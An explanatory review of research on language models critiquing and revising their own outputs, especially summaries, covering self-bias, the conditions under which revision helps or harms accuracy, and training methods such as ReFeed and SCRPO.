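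- The revision adds a new error. The critic rightly asks for the bus diversion, but the reviser sends the buses along the southern ring road instead of the northern one.

These failures can cancel out everything the loop achieves. Suppose that a batch of summaries has 100 sentences, of which 10 are wrong.

| | Wrong at first | Correct at first |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10 | 90 |
| Flagged by the critic | 4 | 9 |
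| Changed by the revision | 3 repaired | 3 spoiled |
| Wrong at the end | 7 | 3 |

There are still 10 wrong sentences, and the user has paid for two extra calls. The critic in this example flags 40% of the wrong sentences and only 10% of the correct ones, which isn't obviously bad. But correct sentences outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so 9 of its 13 flags are false alarms.

### The condition for improvement

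Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect of revision on a model's answers, which works equally well for sentences. Let a be the share that is correct at first, r the share of wrong sentences that the loop repairs (the recovery rate), and h the share of correct sentences that it spoils (the harm rate). Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

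Accuracy therefore improves only if

r ÷ h > a ÷ (1 − a)

In the example, a is 0.9, so the loop reduces errors only if the recovery rate is more than nine times the harm rate. It is exactly nine times (3/10 against 3/90), so the loop introduces as many errors as it fixes.

This condition is harder to meet when the draft is better. With the same two rates, a loop given 20 wrong sentences in 100 would repair 6 and spoil about 3 correct ones. Given only 2 wrong sentences in 100, it would repair fewer than 1 and still spoil about 3. If the rates stayed constant over many rounds, every batch of 100 would drift towards 10 wrong sentences, regardless of its starting quality. In practice the recovery rate would probably fall, because the critic could not find most of the errors left after the first round.

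Zhang measured both rates for 29 open models that answered questions and then reconsidered their answers without outside help. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no reading comprehension questions.

| Model and task | Correct at first | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
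| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed correct answers to wrong ones at more than three times the larger one's rate, but its accuracy still rose 25 points because it started with few correct answers. If it had started at 80%, its accuracy would have fallen by about eight points at the same rates. Olmo corrected the smallest share of its errors but still improved on BoolQ because it kept nearly all of its correct answers.

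Across all models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a set of questions about cause and effect. The wording of the request also mattered. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reconsidering the same BoolQ answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, while forceful instructions to switch answers changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

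One remedy is to revise only some answers. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5 7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a small classifier decided from the first answer whether to revise. This supports the idea behind LLM-ReSum, which leaves high-scoring drafts unchanged. However, Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory, and in one test a 28-point gain from revising was lost because the classifier kept the first answers.

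### Self-bias grows from round to round

A critic is more likely to miss or approve errors if it favours its own writing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, define self-bias as the average gap between the score that a model gives its own output and the output's true quality:

self-bias = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (model's score − true score)

A positive value means the model is too generous. The paper also calculates distance skewness, because large errors in one direction can cancel many small ones in the other. Distance skewness is 0 when overestimates and underestimates are symmetric, and approaches 1 when the errors all fall on one side.

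The experiments covered translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, writing a text that contains about 30 given concepts, and solving mathematics problems. They did not cover summarisation. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8×7B and DeepSeekMoE, all now several generations old. Each model criticised and revised its output for up to ten rounds, and the loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous version.

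For translations, the scale ran from 0 (perfect) down to −25, with one point off for each minor error and five for each major one. Xu and colleagues mostly estimated true quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba by each of three models, both before the first revision and after the tenth.

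| Model | Self-bias, first draft | Self-bias, after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations. The bias grew because the models gave higher scores to translations that had not improved.

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which gets the animals, their age and the medical result wrong. The human score and GPT-4's own score were both −11. After two rounds of refinement, the translation had "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and "he added" had become "he elaborated". All the serious errors remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave itself 0, a perfect score.

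Some of this growth would occur even if a model had no preference for its own writing, because a loop that keeps only higher-scoring revisions tends to keep overrated ones. This selection effect can be strong. In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, Mixtral's self-bias was 10.1 when it chose the best of four of its own translations and 18.5 when it chose from 32. But selection can't explain the bias in the first drafts, which was already large.

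Models also seem to give higher ratings to text in their own style. Xu and colleagues had another system translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to paraphrase the translations. GPT-4 and Gemini had rated the original translations too low. The paraphrases were mostly worse, but the models rated them as improvements. When a model repeatedly critiques and revises a text, each revision moves it closer to the model's own style, which alone can raise the score.

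An automatic metric showed that the revisions steadily improved fluency and understandability for all three models. If the same happens with summaries, a critique-and-refine loop could make an unfaithful summary more convincing without making it more faithful.

Larger models were less biased, at least within the LLaMA 2 family. On Yoruba, the self-bias of the 70-billion-parameter model levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models kept growing. But a strong draft can make self-assessment harder. On the concepts task, GPT-4 used every concept in about 40% of its first drafts, compared with about 2% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was still more biased in the early rounds because it had difficulty detecting the one or two concepts it had left out.

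Outside feedback had the clearest effect. A separate model, InstructScore, gave the translating models the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. All three models' translations then improved from round to round. The score for the sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −2 and then −1, with the animals, their age and their recovery all correct. However, InstructScore had access to the human translation, which no critic has in ordinary use.

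### Losing correct answers

Self-bias explains why errors survive. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined the opposite problem, in which a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and then answered again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

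| Model and task | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 lost half of its accuracy on CommonSenseQA after one round of self-critique. The wrong options in that test are often somewhat relevant to the question, so a model looking for a problem can easily find a reason to switch. In their mathematics example, they prompt the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Softer wording did not reliably help. When they asked Llama 2 only to verify its answer, it lost much less accuracy on GSM8K but even more on CommonSenseQA.

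Earlier studies had reported large gains on these tests. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule, which used the correct answers to end the loop as soon as the model was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. In the formula, the rule sets the harm rate to zero, because the model never revises a correct answer.

Huang and colleagues also reran the concepts task from Self-Refine, where large gains had suggested that a loop was good at adding missing content. Self-Refine's first prompt did not clearly state that the draft had to use all the concepts, but in the feedback step the model had to identify the missing ones. With the original prompts, GPT-3.5's coverage rose from 53.0% to 61.1% after seven calls. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%, and running the loop on those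 drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%. A loop that improves a summary's coverage may likewise be making up for a vague first prompt.

### Is summarising a favourable case?

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024. It found no convincing evidence that models could improve their best first answers on general tasks using only prompts and their own feedback. Self-correction did work in three situations: when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running a computer program; when developers had trained the model on a large amount of feedback; and when checking an answer was much easier than producing it. As in Self-Refine, the main limit was the models' ability to criticize their answers rather than their ability to revise them.

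Kamoi and colleagues give naming politicians born in New York as an example of an easily checked task. Producing a list is hard, but the model can check the names one at a time. A summary can also be split into separate claims, which the critic can check against the source. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that self-correction might work for summarisation because language models already serve as judges of summaries. That reason is weaker now that such judges are known to overrate faithfulness.

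The source helps more with some errors than with others:

| Fault in the draft | What the critic has to do |
|---|---|
| A slip, such as "months" for "weeks" | Find the right sentence and compare |
| A misreading of the source | Understand a passage that the same model has already misunderstood |
| A claim with no support | Search the whole source and find nothing |
| An omission | Decide what matters in the whole source |

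Only the first of these is clearly easier than writing the summary. A critic that shares the writer's misreading will confirm it, as GPT-4 did when translating the Yoruba sentence about diabetic mice. Having the source sentence in every round did not help, because GPT-4 could not read Yoruba well enough. Current models misread English news far less often, so self-critique should work much better for summaries of short articles than it did for that translation. Whether it works for long or technical documents is more doubtful.

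The source also gives the critic no new information, since the writer had it too. A second pass can still help by focusing on one claim at a time, but a prompt for a general critique does not ensure that.

### Newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on logic, reasoning, expert knowledge and word games. On average across the models, self-correction improved results on every benchmark, so the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is now too pessimistic.

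The gains were largest where answers were easy to check. In one task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list held. Solutions to this task are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no correct answers became wrong. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, a slight net loss. On a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, so a small net change can hide many new errors even for a strong model.

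In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku's score fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when it critiqued its own clues. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, so it was hardly judging the clues. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning sign. The same check is easy to run on a summarising loop by counting how often the critic leaves a draft unchanged.

Stav and colleagues did not test summarisation, which they name as a task where the standard for a good answer is less clear, so their results may not apply to summaries. They also did not compare self-correction with several independent first attempts, so extra computation may account for part of the gains.

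Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a more accurate DeepSeek model. The paper's hypothesis, based on a comparison of three models, is that weak models make shallow mistakes, while strong models make deeper ones that are harder to fix on review. If it is right, better models have fewer errors to correct and correct a smaller share of them.

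### Correcting other systems' summaries

The evidence is more encouraging when a model edits summaries it did not write. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (Lee, Li and Ouyang, 2025) tested language models on correcting news summaries by older systems. A critic model first rated a summary's faithfulness from 1 to 5. If the score was below 5, the same model, in a new session, found the faulty passage and rewrote the summary. These steps repeated until the summary scored 5 or had gone through five rounds.

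The edited summaries scored higher on three automatic faithfulness metrics. QAFactEval, which compares answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the article, agreed best with human judgements among the existing metrics examined.

| Summaries | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.43 | 0.795 | 0.374 |
| Edited by Gemini Pro | 3.48 | 0.923 | 0.391 |
| Edited by Mixtral 8×7B | 3.50 | 0.941 | 0.403 |
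| Edited by Llama 3.3 70B | 3.64 | 0.803 | 0.392 |

The loop did not use these metrics, so the gains are more credible than a rise in the critic's own score would be, though they could partly reflect copying from the article. The paper also reports an improvement of about 50% between the first and last rounds of editing, with most summaries passing after four rounds. In SummIt, by contrast, later rounds led to over-correction.

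Lee and colleagues also compared ways of reasoning about errors before editing. With Mixtral on one-sentence XSum summaries, the QAFactEval score was 2.55 when the prompt just asked for a more consistent summary, 2.71 when the model first located the faulty passage, 2.46 when it named the type of error, and 2.55 when it did both. The FactCC score, however, was highest when the model did both. Locating the error therefore helped more reliably than naming its type. Naming the type seemed useful mainly when the model correctly identified a wrong action, a wrong person or thing, or information that was not in the article.

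The model did not have to locate errors accurately. The passages it chose overlapped little with those that human annotators had marked, but giving it the human-marked passages made the edits no better overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than finding the exact passage. The result may also mean that much of the benefit came from a second attempt with a clear instruction to be faithful, rather than from the critique's content.

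Two differences limit what the study implies for self-critique. The editing models had not written the summaries, so they could not be biased towards their own writing. The summaries also came from systems that made many errors, which makes the condition for improvement easiest to meet. The critic using Llama 3.3 had a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Suppose it correctly judges 75% of faithful summaries and 75% of unfaithful ones. If 70 summaries in 100 are unfaithful, seven in eight of its flags will be right, but if only 10 are unfaithful, just one in four will be.

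Using a separate detector is another way to avoid self-bias. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a system in which a hallucination detector marks unsupported content in a summary of a hospital stay, such as an ultrasound result that the records do not mention. A model revises the summary until the detector finds nothing more or the system reaches its limit on rounds. Errors the detector cannot recognise will remain, and its false alarms will lead to needless edits.

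### Always naming three flaws

A critic can also fail by approving nearly everything, as ChatGPT did with the mathematics answers in Self-Refine. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by requiring the critic to find exactly three flaws. The prompt tells the model to act as "a pedantic quality auditor" and find three inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements in the draft. A second prompt tells it to correct all three. The fixed number rules out an empty critique and makes it easy to check that the critic followed its instructions.

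The test used only ten runs of one prompt, in which GPT-5 wrote a project plan for a data system and then revised it. GPT-5 also judged the plans and preferred the revised one every time. A project plan with many requirements probably has three things worth fixing. The test included no summaries, and the judge shared any preferences that the critic had. Freeman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also note that the critic may list three points of style when it finds nothing more serious.

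Requiring the critic to name three flaws in every summary guarantees false alarms when a summary is sound. If the earlier 100 sentences with 10 errors are divided into 20 summaries of five sentences, the critic must name 60 flaws. Even if it finds all 10 errors, the other 50 flaws concern something else. If the reviser introduces an error into a correct sentence in response to a third of those, as in the first example, it adds about 17 errors and removes at most 10.

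That estimate is probably too harsh, because many of the 50 would be omissions or matters of style. Every summary leaves something out, so a critic can always find something to add.

A critic of the corrected bridge summary could fairly list the missing buses as the first flaw. The second might be that the summary omits who will pay, which is in the source but less important. The third might be that the summary doesn't explain how the closure affects local businesses. The source doesn't mention businesses, so a reviser that must correct every flaw has to invent something. SummIt's evaluator gave the same kind of feedback when it called for the effect on patients.

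Requiring exactly three flaws also works badly for poor drafts. If a summary has six errors, a critic that stops at three leaves the rest for a later round, which may not happen. Over repeated rounds, the critique can never show that the summary is finished, because it always lists three flaws.

Requiring the critic to follow a fixed procedure would be safer than requiring it to find a fixed number of faults. The critic could list every claim in the summary next to the source sentence that supports it, and flag only the claims for which it finds none. It would then have to write something about every draft, but could still pass a sound one.

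## Training models on critiques and revisions

A model prompted to ignore bad suggestions may not be good at recognising them. Two recent systems use training instead. ReFeed (2025) trains a small model to check feedback before acting on it, but the model still revises a draft for each summary. SCRPO (2025) trains a model on its own critiques and revisions so that it writes a more faithful summary in one pass.

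### When feedback conflicts

Feedback that improves one quality of a summary can damage another. Suppose a critic makes these comments on the faulty draft of the bridge story:

- Faithfulness: the sentence about the repairs is wrong.
- Coverage: the bus diversion is missing.
- Conciseness: the sentence about the repairs is unnecessary.

Deleting that sentence would satisfy the comments on faithfulness and conciseness, but the summary would no longer mention the cost of the repairs. Changing "months" to "weeks" is better, provided the reviser disregards the mistaken comment on conciseness. Mentioning the buses improves coverage but adds another claim that could be wrong.

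ReFeed measured these effects by having Llama 3.1 8B revise summaries from UniSumEval, a public test set. The same kind of model wrote the feedback using FineSurE, which lists unfaithful sentences, missing key facts and sentences without a key fact. GPT-4o then scored the revisions with FineSurE.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
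| None (the draft) | 78.0 | 46.4 | 76.4 | 66.9 |
| Faithfulness only | 80.7 | 45.9 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| Coverage only | 80.4 | 62.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Conciseness only | 76.7 | 44.2 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| All three in turn, in separate conversations | 78.4 | 51.5 | 84.8 | 71.6 |
| All three in turn, in one conversation | 78.9 | 53.2 | 80.0 | 70.7 |
| All three at once | 80.1 | 56.0 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| All three at once, with ReFeed | 82.7 | 60.0 | 83.4 | 75.3 |

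Feedback on conciseness alone lowered both faithfulness and coverage, and feedback on faithfulness alone lowered coverage slightly. Two earlier methods that correct only faithfulness lowered coverage by 2.6 and 3.6 points in the same test.

Feedback on coverage alone, however, raised all three scores, and its average was higher than that of any other method except ReFeed. This suggests that the scores conflict mainly when feedback asks for removals, which lower coverage, and that requests for additions do little harm. But the scoring favours additions. If one of a summary's three sentences is faulty, adding a correct sentence raises faithfulness from 67% to 75% without fixing the error. Adding a key fact can raise conciseness in the same way.

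### How ReFeed learns to question feedback

The developers built a training set called SumFeed-CoT. They took 200 texts from each of seven datasets, including news, medical papers and meetings, and had 13 language models summarise them. Llama 3.1 8B and the larger 70B version wrote feedback on the summaries. QwQ-32B-preview, an open reasoning model, then acted as a teacher. It received the document, the summary, the feedback and an example of an ideal summary, with instructions to:

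1. consider what an ideal summary should achieve;
2. decide which feedback is valid;
3. revise the summary using only the valid feedback;
4. check whether any change harms another quality, and backtrack if it does.

The developers filtered out badly formatted and unsuccessful attempts, keeping 7,713 of about 29,000 examples. The reasoning in these examples averages about 1,400 tokens. The developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write this reasoning and the revised summary without seeing the ideal summary, which would not be available in ordinary use.

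One example concerns a hospital's legal settlement with patients whom a doctor had secretly recorded. The feedback marked six of the summary's nine sentences as unfaithful, but only one was, giving the year the doctor started work as 1888 instead of 1988. A model that followed all the feedback deleted several faithful sentences along with the wrong date. Faithfulness and conciseness rose to 100%, but coverage fell from 71% to 57%. ReFeed rejected the incorrect feedback and corrected the year, but its revision left out a sentence about the harm to patients that it had identified as important in its reasoning.

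### Poor feedback and changes of order

To test how much bad feedback matters, the developers compared feedback from Llama 3.1 8B with better feedback from the 70B model. The 8B model's mistakes were its own, not planted for the test. With its feedback, ReFeed's scores fell by 1.9 points for faithfulness, 2.5 for coverage and 0.6 for conciseness. A model without ReFeed's training, given all the feedback at once, lost 3.2, 4.0 and 1.2 points. ReFeed's average lead over that model grew from about one point with the better feedback to about two with the weaker feedback.

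The order of the feedback had a large effect when the model handled one quality at a time in separate conversations. The coverage score was 63.2 when the model revised for coverage last and 55.3 when it revised for conciseness last, probably because the final revision cut material that an earlier one had added. When the model received all the feedback at once, coverage varied by only 1.5 points. ReFeed reduced this variation to 0.5 points, but a version trained without shuffling the feedback also varied by 1.5, so the extra stability came from the shuffling.

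It is harder to tell how much of ReFeed's advantage comes from questioning feedback. The developers trained another copy of Llama on about 4,000 examples in which the teacher explained and followed the feedback instead of judging it. This copy did worse than the untrained model. When ReFeed was trained on the same inputs, it scored about two points higher than the copy, but with good feedback it only matched the untrained model. (These comparisons use averages recalculated from the published composite scores, which seem to divide the sum of three scores by four.) ReFeed's teacher also had an ideal summary and definitions of factual errors, which the other teacher lacked. These may have improved the examples as much as the instruction to question feedback did.

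Human ratings support ReFeed more strongly. Three postgraduate students checked revisions for 15% of the test documents:

| Version | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 77.4 | 42.8 | 80.6 |
| All feedback at once | 84.5 | 52.0 | 81.1 |
| ReFeed | 87.3 | 54.2 | 88.7 |

The students did not rate revisions based on coverage feedback alone, the simplest rival and the closest by automatic scores.

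ReFeed took 40 seconds per revision, compared with 197 for its teacher model. But it still needs a draft and feedback as input, so most of the work in a critique-and-refine loop remains.

### How SCRPO turns a loop into training data

SCRPO, short for Self Critique and Refinement-based Preference Optimization, needs no larger teacher. Hu, Koppula and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Self Critique and Refinement for Faithful LLM Summarization*, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for every step. For each document, the model does the following:

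1. It writes a one-sentence summary.
2. It splits the summary into separate facts and labels each as entailed by the document, contradicted by it or neither. The hallucination score is the share of facts that are not entailed.
3. If the score is above zero, it revises the summary, using the list of unsupported facts and making as few changes as possible.

The model repeats these steps several times per document. A program then forms a preference pair. The rejected summary is the draft with the highest hallucination score, and the chosen summary is the revision of the lowest-scoring flagged draft. If the bridge draft contained four facts and the model flagged only "six months", its score would be 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. None of the drafts are human-written, so the model does not learn from unsupported claims in reference summaries.

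The model does not score the revisions. The program treats the chosen summary as better because it came from a less faulty draft and was revised.

### The preference objective

Training adjusts a small set of added parameters, θ, to maximise the average of this expression over all the pairs:

log σ(β × [log(πθ(y⁺|x) ÷ π(y⁺|x)) − log(πθ(y⁻|x) ÷ π(y⁻|x))]) + α × log πθ(y⁺|x)

Here x is the document, y⁺ the chosen summary and y⁻ the rejected one. The original model writes a given summary with probability π, and the model in training writes it with probability πθ. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

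The part before the plus sign is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs. It trains the model to raise the probability of the chosen summary relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. At the start, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the chosen summary and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets is log 4. With β set to 1, σ then gives 0.8. A larger β brings σ close to 1 after a smaller change, so training then pushes the model less strongly away from the original.

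DPO can improve its score by making both summaries less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. The last term counters this by directly rewarding a high probability for the chosen summary, and α sets the term's weight.

### Training compared with refinement at the time of use

Hu and colleagues trained on 10,000 documents from each of XSum, CNN/DM and SAMSum. They also tested the same critique and revision steps in a loop without training. Each table cell gives the MiniCheck score, from 0 to 1, followed by GPT-4's faithfulness rating.

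| Method | XSum | CNN/DM | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.701 / 4.16 | 0.715 / 4.45 | 0.437 / 4.17 |
| Refinement at the time of use | 0.722 / 4.23 | 0.746 / 4.48 | 0.470 / 4.21 |
| Training on ranked drafts, no revision | 0.738 / 4.33 | 0.752 / 4.53 | 0.487 / 4.32 |
| Training on chosen summaries only | 0.735 / 4.23 | 0.763 / 4.53 | 0.498 / 4.27 |
| SCRPO with a yes-or-no critique | 0.748 / 4.25 | 0.803 / 4.55 | 0.498 / 4.32 |
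| SCRPO | 0.761 / 4.38 | 0.806 / 4.65 | 0.523 / 4.42 |

SCRPO's gains on MiniCheck were almost three times the loop's. An LLM judge's scores for coherence and relevance stayed the same or rose slightly, except for a drop of 0.03 in coherence on CNN/DM. However, the loop was a modest baseline, since it wrote one draft and apparently revised it once, while SCRPO learned from several draft summaries of each training document. Hu and colleagues did not test a loop that also wrote several drafts and kept the best.

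Revision accounts for only part of the gain. When the model ranked its own drafts and trained on the best and worst without revising them, it achieved 41 to 62% of SCRPO's improvement on MiniCheck. The yes-or-no critique tells the reviser only that the summary is unfaithful, which is close to refinement without feedback. It produced 71 to 97% of the improvement on MiniCheck, but only about half of the improvement measured by GPT-4's ratings. As with the Reddit summaries, much of the benefit does not depend on the critique identifying the fault.

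Training on one kind of text partly carries over to another. A model trained on CNN/DM scored 0.793 on XSum, higher than the model trained on XSum. But a model trained on XSum scored 0.471 on the SAMSum chats, almost the same as the critique-and-refine loop.

Hu and colleagues give no timings, but the methods can be compared by the number of calls they need. For a summary with four facts, the loop needs seven calls: one for the draft, one to list the facts, four to check them and one to revise. SCRPO needs one, but building its training data would take 350,000 calls, given five drafts per document (an assumed number), seven calls per draft and 10,000 documents. At a saving of six calls per summary, SCRPO would make up for these after about 58,000 summaries, not counting the training. It therefore suits a company that summarises similar documents in bulk and can fine-tune the model. For someone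 with a few dozen reports, a loop needs fewer calls overall.

### Does training fix blind spots in place?

A model that trains on its own judgements might learn to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the critic never notices that "six months" should be "six weeks". If this is a draft's only error, the draft gets a score of zero and never enters the training data. If the critic notices another error, the reviser corrects that one and leaves "six months" in the chosen summary. When the rejected summary has the same mistake, DPO gives the model little reason to change it, but the α term makes the whole chosen summary more likely, including the mistake. When the rejected summary has "six weeks", the pair can teach the model to prefer the error.

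The critic's false alarms can also do harm. If it often objects to correct figures such as the £400,000, the summaries chosen for training will tend to lack them, and the model will learn to leave out costs.

Occasional misses are less serious, because the training data still favours the right behaviour if the critic overlooks an error in one document but catches similar errors in most others. Hu and colleagues think this pooling of knowledge across documents explains why SCRPO beats the loop. One of their examples fits that explanation. A Mexican politician claimed to have 17 of the 18 votes needed to lead the Organization of American States, which has 34 members. The original model wrote that he had the support of "17 out of 18 member states". The loop left this error in place, while the trained model gave the correct account. In another example, about an election in New Zealand, the loop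 introduced an error by describing a result of 50 seats to 49 as a tie, which the trained model did not do.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) describes the limit as the generation-verification gap, which is the improvement available from favouring the outputs that a verifier scores highly. If a model's checks cannot separate its good outputs from its bad ones, they provide no useful training signal. The gap also shrinks as the model improves. For a model that is 99% accurate, the gap is at most one percentage point, and the remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

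SCRPO's test of model size is consistent with this. The 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 became more faithful on XSum, but the 0.5- and 1.5-billion versions became much less faithful, apparently because weak critiques made poor training data. Hu and colleagues tested nothing larger than 7 billion, so it is unclear how much a stronger model would gain.

Human readers confirmed that training made the 7-billion-parameter model's summaries more faithful. Six annotators compared its summaries of 80 XSum articles before and after training. They found the trained model's summary more faithful in 24% of comparisons and the original's in 1%, with 75% ties. On general quality, the trained model won 31% and lost 28%. But the annotators had to call two unfaithful summaries a tie, however many errors each had. The results therefore show that training removed errors, but not how many remained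 or whether the critic had missed them. A direct test would have people mark the errors in summaries from both models and check which ones the original critic could detect. If training entrenched the critic's blind spots, the errors the critic could not detect would persist or increase. The annotators also did not compare SCRPO with refinement at the time of use, so the evidence that training works better comes from automatic scores.

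A second round of SCRPO training would add another risk, because the first round would have altered the critic. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which examines a model trained on its own judgements of moral arguments, points out that when the judge and the writer share parameters, training changes both. A single round of SCRPO avoids this problem because the original model writes all the critiques before training starts.

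### Outside critics

An outside critic can supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* compares several ways of improving Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of hospital stays. Clinicians counted the hallucinations without knowing which method had produced each summary:

| Method | Hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Direct summary | 29 |
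| Refinement without a detector | 31 |
| Refinement with the better of two detectors | 22 |
| Preference training on detector-guided revisions | 15 |
| Training on clinicians' own summaries | 57 |

Refinement without a detector did not help, and training on summaries by clinicians nearly doubled the errors. Preference training with a detector worked best. It reduced unsupported claims from 21 to 7, but claims that contradicted the source stayed at 8. The detector matches clinical terms in the summary with those in the source, so it may easily miss a contradiction that uses the right terms. That cannot be the whole explanation, because refinement with the same detector left only one contradiction. Because the counts are so small, chance may also have contributed.

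Combining critics can help when they make different mistakes. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, trained models on pairs of similar summaries, using two automatic metrics to decide which was more faithful. In one test on XSum, Llama 3.2 3B started with an AlignScore of 86.1. Training with either metric alone lowered this to 85.5 or 84.3, but training only on pairs where the metrics agreed raised it to 87.1. Requiring agreement filters out mistakes that only one metric makes, but not mistakes that both make.

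Outside critics do not solve the conflict between faithfulness and coverage. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, summaries from the models Ye and colleagues trained beat those from the original models in only 39 to 51% of comparisons. The trained models reduced the risk of error by leaving out details. A version of SCRPO that chose pairs more simply had a similar problem. It raised the MiniCheck score on XSum to 0.828, compared with the standard version's 0.761, but lowered the relevance score from the original model's 4.18 to 3.97.

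Training on several qualities at once may limit this loss. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2025) reports that detailed, high-quality feedback on faithfulness, coverage and conciseness significantly improved summaries. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on such feedback produced summaries that people preferred to those of Llama 3 70B.
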